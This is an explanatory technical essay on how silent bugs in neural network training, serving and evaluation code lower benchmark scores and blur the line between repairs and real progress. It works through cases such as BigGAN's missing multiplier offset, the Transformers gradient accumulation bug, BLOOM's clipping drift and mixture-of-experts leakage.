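# Implementation bugs and the measurement of progress in neural network capability

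## What is a silent bug, and why does a network that has one still work?

A silent bug is a mistake in a computer program that gives wrong or worse results without an error message or a crash. Silent bugs occur in all kinds of software, but they matter especially in neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image generators. Programmers write code that automatically adjusts a network until its answers match a large set of examples, and if that code contains a mistake, the adjustment usually goes ahead anyway. The resulting network works, but less well than one produced by correct code. Its makers often have no correct version to compare it with, so they may assume the weaker result is the best the method can do.

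Researchers track AI progress largely through test scores. A silent bug often lowers a score, and fixing the bug raises it. Such a fix is a repair, meaning a change that makes code do what its programmers already intended. In a table of results, a repair looks the same as algorithmic progress, where a better method or better data gives better results from the same amount of computation. It also looks the same as scaling progress, where the gain comes from more computation, a larger network or more data. Some commentators even trace sudden jumps in AI capability to one-line repairs. To tell these gains apart, we first need to know what goes into a score and why a faulty network can still work.

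### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, and those numbers are its weights. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, describe the basic building block of nearly all such networks. It takes a list of input numbers, multiplies each by its own weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output might indicate what the photograph shows. A network arranges many of these units in layers. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, usually after passing through a simple non-linear function.

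Training is the search for good weights. For each training example the programmer supplies the desired answer, d, and the difference between d and the network's output is the error. The loss is a single number that gathers up the errors, for instance the average of (d − s)² over all the examples; lower is better. Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. For every weight, the code works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then it moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

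w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For a single unit with squared error, the gradient for weight wᵢ is −2(d − s)xᵢ, so each correction is proportional to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his doctoral student Hoff published this rule in 1960. In its obituary of Widrow, Stanford Engineering describes the rule as a way for machines to learn by measuring their errors and correcting them step by step. In networks with several layers, backpropagation finds the gradients by working backwards from the output.

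The training procedure uses the loss and gradients that the code computes, including any mistakes in them, regardless of what the programmer intended.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Running the finished network on new inputs is called inference, and the software that does it is the serving code.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the benchmark score is the result, often the share of tasks that the network gets right. This score can depend on much besides the network's weights, as an early case shows. Between 1958 and 1967, the research institute SRI built a series of pattern-recognition machines for the US Army. *Two Early Neural Net Implementations* (Swaine, 1989) reports that the second machine, MINOS II, learned to sort 50 aerial photographs into those with tanks and those without. It then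 classified 32 of 34 new photographs correctly, a score of 94 per cent. An array of 1,024 lenses sampled each photograph, and a preprocessor reduced the result to a 100-bit code before it reached the machine's weights. A row of dirty lenses would have lowered the score without changing any weights.

The same holds for a language model today, with software in place of lenses. If w stands for the weights, R for the serving code and H for the harness (the software that gives a model its test tasks, runs its answers and scores them), then

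score = H(R(w)), where w = T(method, data, compute)

and T is the training code. A mistake in T is a training bug. A mistake in R is a serving bug. An evaluation bug is a mistake in the test itself: in its tasks, its environment, its prompts, or the way the harness extracts and grades answers. Any of them can move the score, and the score alone gives no hint of which one did.

This makes a bug a potential confound, a factor other than the one under study that changes the result. For example, a laboratory's old model might score 60 and its new model, trained with a new method, 66. If an engineer also fixed a mistake in the program that loads the training data between the two runs, the six-point gain has two possible causes. Only a further run, with the old method and the corrected loader, could show how much each contributed. Nobody will think to do that run if the engineer didn't know the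 fix mattered, or made it by accident while rewriting the file.

A bug shared by both methods in a comparison does less harm than a bug in only one, but its effects do not always cancel out, because it may hurt one method more than the other.

### Hidden and lost capability

Suppose a vision model's serving code swaps red and blue in every picture before the network receives it. The network mistakes ripe tomatoes for something else, and its score drops. When an engineer fixes the swap, the score rises with the same weights, because the model could already recognise tomatoes. Hidden capability here means something the trained weights can do but the measured score does not show. An evaluation bug can also hide capability. For example, a grader that accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2" marks a correct answer wrong, and fixing the grader raises the score without changing the model.

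If the colour swap is in the training code and affects a random half of the pictures, the network learns that tomatoes may be red or blue and that colour is a poor guide to what a thing is. Correcting the code afterwards does not change what the network has learned. Lost capability is anything the weights lack that the training method would have taught the network if the code had been correct. To recover it, the laboratory has to train again, which produces a different set of weights.

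The effect of a serving bug is easier to measure than that of a training bug. To test for capability hidden by a serving bug, an engineer runs the existing weights through corrected code and compares the scores. Measuring how much capability was lost to a training bug requires repeating the training without it, which for a large model can take weeks on expensive hardware. Laboratories have good reason to fix the bug and move on to the next model instead, which leaves the size of the loss unknown. The two kinds of bug also distort earlier measurements differently. A serving bug makes them underrate the model itself, while a training bug makes the model worse, so they underrate the method behind it.

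### How training works around a fault

A unit with two inputs can show why a faulty network still learns. Suppose the right answer is always d = x₁ + x₂, where each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph might. A unit that always outputs zero has an average squared error of 3.6. Training a unit without the bug brings both weights to 1 and the error to zero.

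Suppose a mistake in the code reverses the sign of the second input. The gradient for w₂ also changes sign, so gradient descent takes w₂ to −1. This cancels the reversal, and the error again falls to zero.

A worse mistake might set the second input to zero. The gradient for w₂ is then always zero, so that weight never changes. But training raises w₁ past 1 until it settles at 1.8, because the first input is correlated with the missing one and can partly make up for it. The average squared error falls by 90 per cent, to 0.36, and then levels off, so a programmer watching the loss sees what looks like healthy training. How much the unit recovers depends on how strongly the inputs are correlated. If they had been uncorrelated, half of the error would have remained.

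Fixing a bug after training can make a network worse, because its weights have adapted to the faulty code. If the programmer corrects the reversed sign but keeps the old weights, the unit computes x₁ − x₂, and its average squared error rises to 4, worse than the 3.6 of a unit that always outputs zero. Training also can't compensate for a bug that first appears in the serving code, because the weights no longer change by then.

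People who built neural networks in hardware saw this behaviour early. Around 1962, Widrow's group at Stanford built a machine called Madaline I, whose roughly 1,000 weights were electrically variable resistors, as Widrow and Lehr describe. The group rushed to finish it late on the night before a technical meeting, and the next day demonstrated it sorting some very complex patterns. They later found that about a fourth of the circuitry was defective, with backwards connections, short circuits and poor solder joints. Widrow concluded in his 1963 account, reprinted in Liu (2024), *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, that "the capacity of the system is diminished but it does not fail."

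A backward connection corresponds to the reversed sign in the example above, and a short circuit or a dead joint is similar to the missing input. Madaline I did not use gradient descent in the strict sense. Its units gave all-or-nothing outputs, and its training rule is older than backpropagation. But like gradient descent, that rule started from errors in the real machine's output, so its corrections took the defects into account.

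Widrow did not measure how much the defects reduced capacity, but experiments from the early 1960s allow a rough estimate. Widrow and Lehr report that a Madaline in those experiments could learn about twice as many random patterns as it had adjustable weights, or about 2,000 patterns for 1,000 weights. If a quarter of those weights had contributed nothing, the network could still have learned about 1,500 patterns, and a demonstration with far fewer would not have revealed the loss.

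MINOS II showed the same tolerance. One day a power plug fell out of the wall, and the machine lost one of its power supplies. Swaine writes that the only evidence of this was a couple of extra rounds of training. The design helped, because each of the nine units in the second layer took a majority vote of seven of the 63 units in the first, so the machine could answer correctly even when some of its parts were wrong. But William Huber, who monitored the project for the Army, wrote in a 1967 paper that the machine's tendency to "train around" defective operations was one of the things that made its performance hard to judge. This is an early statement of the measurement problem, which is that when a machine compensates for its defects, its builders can't clearly tell how well it would perform without them.

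Most modern networks are software, and the best-known account of silent bugs in them is *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), by the deep-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy. He starts with a contrast to ordinary programming, where a program stops with an error if a function receives a whole number instead of text or is missing an argument. In a neural network program, every part can be valid code and every array of numbers can have the right shape, while the arrangement as a whole is wrong. Tests for single functions rarely catch this. Karpathy writes that most of the time a misconfigured network will train but "silently work a bit worse".

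Karpathy's leading example concerns data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training pictures to make the data more varied. A common alteration is to mirror a picture left to right. If the task depends on direction, such as marking which way an arrow points, the code must mirror the label too. If the programmer forgets this, the mirrored pictures carry wrong labels. Karpathy reports that the network can still work pretty well, because it can learn to detect that a picture is mirrored and then reverse its prediction. Pictures contain many clues that they are mirrored, such as backwards lettering. At test time no picture is mirrored, so the network doesn't reverse its predictions and its answers are right. The bug still does harm, because part of the network is used for an unnecessary detector, and where a picture offers no clue the network has learned from contradictory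 labels.

Training code handles examples in batches, each stored as one large block of numbers. Karpathy has also several times come across code that rearranges this block with the wrong command and mixes numbers from different examples, so that the calculation for one photograph includes data from others. The network again typically trains fairly well, because it learns to ignore the data from other examples. He also warns about schedules that lower the learning rate as training proceeds. A schedule copied from a project with a much larger or smaller dataset can bring the rate close to zero long before the network has finished learning, and the loss curve then flattens as it would at the end of a successful run.

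A silent bug can lie deep in the software. One programmer spent days looking for the cause of a disappointing classification accuracy, believing that the model or its mathematics was at fault. The error was in a new, custom-made matrix multiplication routine that the existing tests did not fully cover. Matrix multiplication computes nearly all of the weighted sums in a network, and the programmer had not realized that gradient descent could work around a mistake there. Gradient descent requires only that some weights give a lower loss than others, which is still the case when a routine turns weights into outputs in a consistently wrong way. The anecdote includes no figures, so it is evidence that the effect exists but not of its usual size.

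### The missing 1 in BigGAN

In 2018 researchers at DeepMind presented BigGAN, an image generator whose pictures were far more realistic than those of earlier systems. It is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks train against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator scores images as real or generated. Google's code library compare_gan included a reimplementation of BigGAN that outsiders could train on their own pictures. This reimplementation had a silent bug in the normalisation layer, one of the most common components of modern networks.

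A normalisation layer keeps the numbers that pass through a network within a steady range. For each channel (one of the many grids of numbers that the network computes on the way to an image) it subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, so that the result x̂ = (x − μ)/σ has mean 0 and variance 1. It then stretches and shifts the result:

y = γx̂ + β

Training adjusts the multiplier γ and the offset β to whatever scale and level work best. In BigGAN they also depend on the class of image the user requests. BigGAN computes the multiplier from Wc, where c is a vector that encodes the class and W is a matrix of weights. At the start of training the entries of W are small random numbers, so Wc is close to zero. The correct formula is therefore γ = 1 + Wc, which starts the multiplier near 1 and lets the signal through almost unchanged, but the code in compare_gan used γ = Wc.

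If Wc is 0.05 for a channel, the correct layer gives y = 1.05x̂ + β, while the faulty layer gives y = 0.05x̂ + β. The faulty layer's signal is 21 times weaker, so the differences between parts of the image almost vanish beside the constant β. For another class, Wc may be −0.05. With the 1 in place, the two classes get multipliers of 1.05 and 0.95, a mild difference that training can build on. Without it, they get 0.05 and −0.05, so the layer flips the feature's sign for one class merely because of the random initialization. Three such layers in a row, with nothing between them to restore the signal, would reduce it to 0.05³, or 1/8,000, of its original strength.

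A multiplier near zero also shrinks the corrections that reach earlier layers, because by the chain rule the gradient that passes back through the layer is ∂L/∂x̂ = γ · ∂L/∂y. But the gradient for the multiplier itself is the sum of x̂ · ∂L/∂y over the positions in the channel, which does not contain γ, so gradient descent can raise a multiplier that starts near zero. Later normalisation layers also rescale a weak signal, and BigGAN has shortcut connections that carry signals past some of its layers. These mechanisms explain how a generator that begins by multiplying nearly everything by zero can learn to produce images.

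An informal group called Tensorfork, which trained image and text generators on computing time donated by Google, ran into the bug. Branwen (2022), a member of the group, describes what happened in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*. The group wanted to train and release versions of BigGAN that produce images 512 pixels across, using the standard ImageNet photographs and collections of anime art. Their runs did not crash. In one experiment they pooled about 110 million images from several collections. By conventional wisdom, this mixture should have made a GAN unstable, but BigGAN trained steadily and kept improving. However, the pictures never became as good as DeepMind's, and the group could not work out why the code was working "but not well enough".

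They had one piece of evidence that, in hindsight, pointed to a problem in training. DeepMind had published the weights of its own generator, and the images the group produced from those weights were fine. Branwen describes the fault as being in the multiplier's starting value, which doesn't matter once finished weights are loaded because they include their own values. Better serving code could not have produced good images from the generator that Tensorfork trained from scratch, so its capability was lost in the sense defined above.

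Shawn Presser, a member of the group, found the bug only after the group had broken up. He reasoned that if compare_gan reproduced BigGAN exactly, its operations should be identical to those in DeepMind's published file. He compared the two operation by operation until he found that the multiplier started at 0 in compare_gan but not in DeepMind's file. In a note on the code-sharing site GitHub, where he posts as shawwn, he gives the repair as a single added line, "gamma += 1.0". His own version of the library includes the repair as an option, but he left it off by default to keep the code compatible with Google's. A user who downloads his version and changes no settings therefore still gets the bug.

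It is easy to leave out the 1 because the textbook formula doesn't include it. In *BigGAN*, a post on the forum of an online machine-learning course, Elemento asks why the course's code adds 1 to the multiplier when this is "nowhere mentioned in the theory". A programmer who writes the layer from the equation y = γx̂ + β alone, and computes γ the same way as β, will omit the 1 and see nothing wrong.

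It is unknown how much the missing 1 reduced image quality. Branwen notes that the pooled run was also far from finished, which alone would have made the images worse. Presser reports that a run after the repair kept improving for two months, but he had also replaced the normalisation method and added a rule that skips the discriminator's training on any example where its loss is already very low. Nobody seems to have run the old and new code with the 1 as the only difference. The operation-by-operation comparison does establish that the bug existed, and the algebra makes it very likely that the bug harmed training.

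Branwen uses the episode to support a broader argument that researchers abandoned GANs for newer image generators largely by historical accident, not because the method had reached its limits. One group's trouble with one library is weak evidence for a claim about a whole field. Still, anyone who judged GANs by compare_gan's results was judging a weaker method than the one DeepMind had published.

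### Where the tolerance ends

Gradient descent can work around a fault only if the loss still reflects the intended task and the gradient still reaches the weights. Karpathy gives an example in which the loss stops reflecting the task. Because of an off-by-one error, a model meant to predict the next item in a sequence receives that item as input. The loss falls easily because the model can copy the answer, but the model is useless in practice, where there is no answer to copy. In another of his examples, the programmer means to limit the size of the gradients but limits the loss instead. When an example's loss is above the limit, a small change in the weights doesn't change the recorded value, so the gradient for that example is zero. The network still learns from the other examples, but not from the ones it gets most wrong.

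Networks often tolerate bugs less well in reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent learns from the rewards its own actions earn. A weak agent gathers poor experience and then learns from it, so the effects of a small fault can compound. Some agents still work despite a bug. Liu recalls a 2022 homework exercise from a Berkeley course in which students had to make a simulated cheetah run and score above 300 to pass. His agent's score fluctuated between about 250 and 300. He passed by repeating the training with different random starting points and handing in the best results. After the deadline, the professor announced that the code given to every student had a one-line bug. It fed past experience to the agent in the order it arrived instead of the random order the algorithm requires. With the line corrected, the score rose smoothly to 350.

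Other agents learn almost nothing until the details are right. In a 2018 passage that Liu quotes, Burda and Edwards, two OpenAI researchers, describe an agent they trained to explore a video game. Seemingly small details determined whether the agent never left the first room or could pass the first level. The details they list, such as keeping the rewards within a predictable range, are careful design choices more than mistakes. But they add that performance also improved noticeably each time they found and fixed a bug.

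The missing 1 in compare_gan may have stopped one version of the network from working at all. shawwn writes that BigGAN-Deep, a deeper variant of the generator, never worked in the library, and he blames the same near-zero multiplier. He does not report a separate test, but the explanation fits the arithmetic, since a deeper network passes its signal through more of these layers. If he is right, the bug disabled the deeper design while only weakening the other. A researcher who had used compare_gan to test whether extra depth improves a generator would have found that depth ruined it, with no error message to suggest otherwise.

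## How do mistakes in training code lower what a network learns?

The missing 1 in compare_gan was a mistake in the network's formula. Bugs also occur in the training loop, the code around the network that repeats the same stages many thousands of times. A data loader fetches a batch of examples, the network computes its answers, and the code calculates a loss from those answers and gradients from the loss. The optimizer then changes the weights using gradient descent or a refinement of it. Large networks train on many GPUs (processors that do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel) at once, so the code must also pass numbers between GPUs and keep their copies of the weights consistent.

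Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, examined 308 resolved bugs in three libraries that spread training and inference over many GPUs: 168 in Microsoft's DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and nine in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. The three most common symptoms were crashes, failed builds and silent bugs, in which the program produces wrong output but otherwise runs normally. The most frequent causes were misuse of a library function, wrong settings, faulty implementation of an algorithm and failure to check a condition that later code relied on. Most kinds of bug were more than twice as common in training as in inference. About 48 per cent of the repairs changed ten lines or fewer.

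Finding the lines of code to fix can be much harder than fixing them, because almost any of the causes can produce any of the common symptoms. In one DeepSpeed case, users saw warnings from a feature they had turned off. The fault was that the GPUs were exchanging numbers in the wrong 16-bit format, which produced infinite gradients.

The sample favours bugs that are easy to notice, such as crashes. A silent bug is counted only after someone has noticed, reported and fixed it. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked at silent errors alone and collected 88 with known causes, mostly from GitHub bug reports. The user's own code and the training library each accounted for 32 per cent, mathematical routines and hardware for 12 per cent each, and compilers for 8 per cent. The researchers picked well-documented cases by hand, so the shares are a rough guide to where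 silent bugs arise and do not show how many training runs have one.

### Data loading

Yu and colleagues describe a past bug in Colossal-AI in which the data loader failed to move on to the next batch and kept supplying the same prompts. A model trained this way still improves on the prompts it sees, so its training curve can look healthy. If the run is meant to cover 100,000 prompts and the loader is stuck on a batch of 100, the model learns from a thousandth of the data. A researcher who used this code to test whether a larger dataset helps would find that it makes no difference.

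Jiang and colleagues give a milder example, in which a user's program enlarged pictures to 1,024 pixels a side instead of resizing them to 224. Each picture had about 21 times as many pixels as intended. Training became much slower, but the loss and accuracy changed as they would in a normal run.

### The gradient accumulation bug

The best-documented mistake in a loss calculation concerns gradient accumulation, a technique for saving memory. A large batch gives steadier gradients than a small one but may not fit on the GPU. The code therefore splits the batch into mini-batches, computes the gradients for one at a time, adds them up, and then changes the weights once. The *Transformers documentation* gives the example of four mini-batches of eight texts, which should produce the same update as a single batch of 32. Transformers is a library from the company Hugging Face for training and running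 open AI models.

Whether the two updates match depends on how the code averages. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each prediction has its own loss. Let S be the summed loss of a mini-batch and n its number of tokens, without the padding that makes short texts as long as their neighbours. For k mini-batches, the correct loss is the total loss divided by the total number of tokens:

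L = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Until October 2024, Transformers took the mean loss of each mini-batch and then averaged those means:

L = (S₁/n₁ + S₂/n₂ + … + Sₖ/nₖ) / k

The formulas give the same loss if every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. Suppose instead that one mini-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The correct loss is (20 + 90)/100 = 1.1, but the faulty formula gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5.

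The error matters mainly because the gradients come from the same formula as the loss shown on the chart. The correct rule gives every token a weight of 1/100. The faulty rule gives each token in the short mini-batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long one 1/180, so a token in the short mini-batch has nine times the influence on the network's weights. The network therefore learns too much from short texts at the expense of long ones.

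Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, credit a programmer called Zhaofeng with finding the error in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with finding it again in October 2024. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) also points out that averaging over small batches changes the weight of each token, and proposes using a sum multiplied by a fixed constant instead.

Daniel and Michael develop Unsloth, a library for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. They kept the full batch at 16 texts and varied how many mini-batches they split it into. The training loss was higher when they used more mini-batches. One popular explanation was rounding error from adding up many gradients. To test whether the averaging was responsible instead, they removed the division by n from the code. The loss curves then coincided,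 which pointed to the averaging as the cause.

They also offer a proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one, but this is wrong as a general claim. If the losses in the example change places, so that the 10 tokens have a mean loss of 1.0 and the 90 tokens 2.0, the correct loss is 1.9 and the faulty one is still 1.5. The proof assumes that every text has the same summed loss, which automatically gives short texts a higher loss per token. Elsewhere in the same post, the two write that the faulty loss may be higher or lower. In general, with ℓ for the mean loss of a mini-batch and n̄ for the average number of tokens,

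faulty loss − correct loss = −Cov(n, ℓ) / n̄

where Cov(n, ℓ) is the covariance between length and loss. The faulty loss is too high when short mini-batches are harder to predict, which may often be the case because a short text gives the model less context, and too low when long ones are harder.

Daniel and Michael tested whether the bug affected the finished model. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights with the full batch and again with different amounts of accumulation, then measured the distance between the resulting weights (the square root of the summed squared differences). Rounding error alone produced a distance of 0.0068. With the faulty averaging, the distance rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of mini-batches grew. The bug therefore moved the weights three to four times as far as rounding did, but this distance does not measure whether the model became worse.

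Hugging Face published its repair a day after Unsloth's post. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes the change, which sums the token losses and divides by the number of tokens in all the mini-batches of the update. To count those tokens in advance, the program has to load every mini-batch before processing the first. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), by a member of the Transformers team, reports a test on a model with 135 million weights. Before the change, the loss curves with and without accumulation were close but visibly different; afterwards they agreed to about five decimal places.

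The same post describes a further complication with training on several GPUs: each GPU has only its own token count, so computing an exact average requires an extra message between them at every step. The fix may also have introduced a new problem. In a forum thread, *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer*, a user of a version released after the first fix reports a much larger loss with accumulation than without it.

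Neither Unsloth nor Hugging Face showed that the bug had lowered a benchmark score. The closest evidence from the same period is in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented chat models. The developers noticed that models trained with their own GPU code did worse than models trained in other settings, such as on Google's TPU chips, and traced the gap largely to this bug. But they adopted a summed loss and searched for a new learning rate at the same time, so their results do not isolate the effect of the averaging. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) later linked a similar bug in another library, OpenRLHF, to lower scores, although a second bug caused most of the drop.

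The bug does no harm when programmers pack texts end to end into blocks of equal length, because every n is then the same and the two formulas give the same result. Programmers often do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, so Unsloth's statement that the bug harmed everyone's training runs, including pretraining, was too broad. Fine-tuning data often consists of separate conversations of very different lengths, so mini-batches seldom contain the same number of tokens.

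### Is equal weight for each text a mistake?

Some programmers disputed that this was a bug. In the Hacker News thread *Bugs in LLM Training*, the user xcodevn called it a feature because it gave every example equal weight, while the fix gives every token equal weight. Weighting examples equally is a reasonable aim, since a one-word answer can matter as much as a page of explanation but has almost no effect on an average over tokens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents both kinds of averaging as legitimate. The choice has practical effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differ only in the line of code that averages the loss, and one of them drifts towards concise answers.

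However, the faulty code gave examples equal weight only when each mini-batch contained exactly one text. With eight texts in a mini-batch, it weighted tokens equally within the mini-batch but unequally between mini-batches, so a text's influence depended on which other texts were in its mini-batch. A programmer who bought a GPU with more memory and doubled the mini-batch size would have changed what the network was learning to do. Daniel Han of Unsloth replied in the thread that training without accumulation already weighted all tokens equally, and that the fix only made training with accumulation do the same. Another user, oergiR, argued that training with the correct average aims to find the network weights that make the training data most probable, whereas the faulty average raises the probabilities of some texts to a power above one and others to a power below one, for no good reason.

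These replies show only that the weighting should not depend on how the code splits the batch, not that weighting by token is better. Fireworks AI, which offers model training as a service, lets users divide by the number of tokens or by the number of texts, and neither result changes with the size of the mini-batches.

Even the corrected rule weights tokens equally only within a single update. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) points out that each update divides its total loss by its own number of tokens, so a token counts for more in an update with fewer tokens. Each token in an update of 1,000 counts ten times as much towards the loss as one in an update of 10,000. Common optimizers rescale the gradients, so the changes to the network's parameters need not differ by the same factor. Code with this imbalance is implementing the standard method as intended.

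### Gradients and the optimizer

A correct loss can still lead to wrong gradients. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance training run that used about a thousand GPUs to train a model that handles both pictures and text. After more than 3,000 steps, an anomaly in the overall size of the gradients triggered an alert. Experts spent five days repeating experiments and swapping components without finding the cause.

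The fault was a race condition in the routine that computes gradients for the embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for each token. In a race condition, two operations use the same memory at once and the result depends on their timing. Under rare combinations of tokens, this corrupted a few rows of the table on a single GPU. The next step read the corrupted rows and spread the error to other GPUs. When the loss first differed from that of a correct run, the difference was only 0.00001, on a loss of more than 4. Zhou and colleagues show how the error spread, but they do not report any resulting drop in benchmark scores.

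Some mistakes with gradients are simpler. Training code normally clears the old gradients before it computes new ones. Jiang and colleagues include a case in which the programmer left out that command, so gradients from earlier batches accumulated and mixed with the new ones. Every update therefore also repeated corrections for weights that had since changed.

A bug can make the optimizer misapply correct gradients. In a DeepSpeed bug that Yu and colleagues describe, the code set the learning rate after the optimizer had changed the weights instead of before, so the optimizer used its default rate, for example 0.001. For comparison, the Tülu 3 developers fine-tuned their smaller model at 0.000005, a rate 200 times lower. A step that is far too large can undo some of what a model learned in earlier training. In another case, from Jiang and colleagues, the programmer created the optimizer before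 altering the model, so the optimizer kept its list of the old weights and never updated the right ones.

Jiang and colleagues list a similar mistake in BloombergGPT, a large commercial language model for finance. Its training code applied weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at each step, to every parameter. Programmers usually exempt the multipliers in normalisation layers, which start at 1 for the reason that compare_gan illustrates.

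### Copies that drifted apart in BLOOM

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion weights. Its training ran from March to July 2022 and took about a million hours of computing, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. The model was too large to fit on one GPU, so the training code used tensor parallelism, which splits each large layer across several GPUs. Each GPU in a group kept a full copy of the normalisation layers, because they contain less than 1 per cent of the weights and splitting them would save little memory and require extra communication.

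Those copies should stay identical, because they start with the same values and receive the same corrections. But DeepSpeed's optimizer had a bug in gradient clipping, which scales down gradients that are too large. The optimizer clipped the copied layers' gradients only on the first GPU. If clipping halved a gradient, the first GPU would change its copy half as much as the others changed theirs. As a result, the copies gradually drifted apart.

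Jiang and colleagues report that the bug caused no error message and no immediate change in the loss or accuracy. This is probably because gradient descent adapted each slice of the network to the copy of each normalisation layer on its own GPU, much as Madaline I adapted to its bad wiring. The damage appears when an engineer merges the slices into a single file, which holds only one version of each normalisation layer, so some slices must then use values they never trained with.

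The developers noticed the problem by luck after 10 days, while investigating another error. Jiang and colleagues give figures for the repair that range from four to 12 days. In March 2022 a developer on the project, thomasw21 (2022), proposed a stopgap that averaged the copies each time the network ran. The stopgap also had a silent bug at first. The command that added up the copies overwrote the stored weight with the total, so four copies with values near 1 would have produced a weight near 4.

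To estimate the harm, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model trained on program code, with each layer split across four GPUs. Merging the slices raised the loss on test data by 2.7 per cent after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7 per cent after 4,000, so the harm grew with training, at least over that short period. The experiment did not measure how uneven clipping affects learning, and it does not give a figure for BLOOM.

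SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights that Hugging Face trained later, had the opposite fault. Parts of it that should have differed started out the same. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes how every GPU in a group used the same random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Slices of a layer that start out identical and receive the same input also receive the same gradients, so training does little to make them differ. The network then has fewer distinct units than its size suggests. The team noticed that the model was weaker than expected only after training it on a trillion tokens, and had to start again.

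This bug may also have affected the team's choice of optimizer. In tests on a smaller model, two newer optimizers, Muon and AdEMAMix, had reached a lower loss than the standard AdamW. At 3 billion weights, both became unstable more often, and the team chose AdamW. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* mentions the parallelism bug as a possible cause but says the team has not confirmed it. If the bug was the cause, it made two better optimizers look as if they did not scale.

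### Expert choice and information from later tokens

Most of the faults above leave a network with less to learn from, or with distorted corrections. A network can also learn badly because training gives it too much information. This can happen in a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers consist of many smaller networks called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, which saves computation, and a router scores how well each token suits each expert.

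The simplest rule sends each token to the experts with the highest scores for it, but some experts may then get far more tokens than others. In expert choice, a method published in 2022, each expert instead takes a fixed number of tokens, those with the highest scores in a group, so that all experts have equal work. But whether an expert takes a token then depends on the tokens that come after it. Suppose an expert has room for one of two tokens, and the first has a score of 0.6. The expert takes the first token if the second scores 0.5, but not if the second scores 0.8. The network can thus learn something about the second token from whether the expert took the first, although its task at that point is to predict the second.

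When the finished model writes text, the later tokens do not exist yet, so this clue is missing. As with Karpathy's off-by-one error, the loss falls, but some of what the network has learned is useless in practice. Expert choice is a deliberate design, but it is a mistake to use it without further precautions in a model that predicts text from left to right, even if the code that implements it is correct.

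Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information could leak. If each token uses K of N experts on average, and R = K/N, one layer can leak more than

K · log₂((1 − R)/R)

bits per token. With 2 of 16 experts, R is 0.125 and the formula gives about 5.6 bits, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15. The figure describes what the routing could carry, and a real network may learn to use much less of it.

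To see whether networks exploit the leak of later tokens, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the group from which each expert chose. With groups of 512 tokens, the loss was abnormally low, by about 10 per cent. The drop did not appear with groups of 2,048 or 8,192. It also disappeared when they shuffled the tokens before forming the groups, so that a token's neighbours in the text were usually in other groups. The researchers, from DeepSeek and Peking University, were proposing a rival way to balance the experts, but the shuffling test is good evidence that the network was exploiting later tokens. The test did not measure how much worse the model's writing became. *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) also treats the leak as a critical limitation, and proposes a version of expert choice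 that compares scores only within each token.

A related leak can occur when an expert has limited capacity and drops the tokens with the lowest scores, because a later token may displace an earlier one. According to rumours, expert choice caused the disappointing performance of Meta's Llama 4, and token dropping caused a problem with Google's Gemini 2 Pro. Both rumours come from a private conversation, and no published code or measurements support them.

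## How do errors in arithmetic hide or destroy capability?

A training program can produce slightly wrong numbers even when all its formulas are right. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it rounds almost every result. Networks tolerate rounding so well that developers choose coarse number formats to save memory and let GPUs work faster. Rounding becomes a problem when the errors are all in the same direction, or when the code adds a small but important number to a much larger one.

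### Number formats and the stalled sum

A floating-point number is the binary version of scientific notation. It has a sign, a significand that holds the digits, and an exponent that sets the scale:

value = ± significand × 2^exponent

More exponent bits let a format represent larger and smaller numbers, while more significand bits let it distinguish numbers that are closer together. FP32, the traditional format, uses 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 but divide them differently between exponent and significand. Google designed BF16 to cover the same range as FP32, but with less precision.

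| | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significand bits (including a leading 1 that needs no storage) | 24 | 11 | 8 |
| Exponent bits | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Largest number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0000001 | 1.001 | 1.008 |
| Adding 1 repeatedly stops at | 16,777,216 | 2,048 | 256 |

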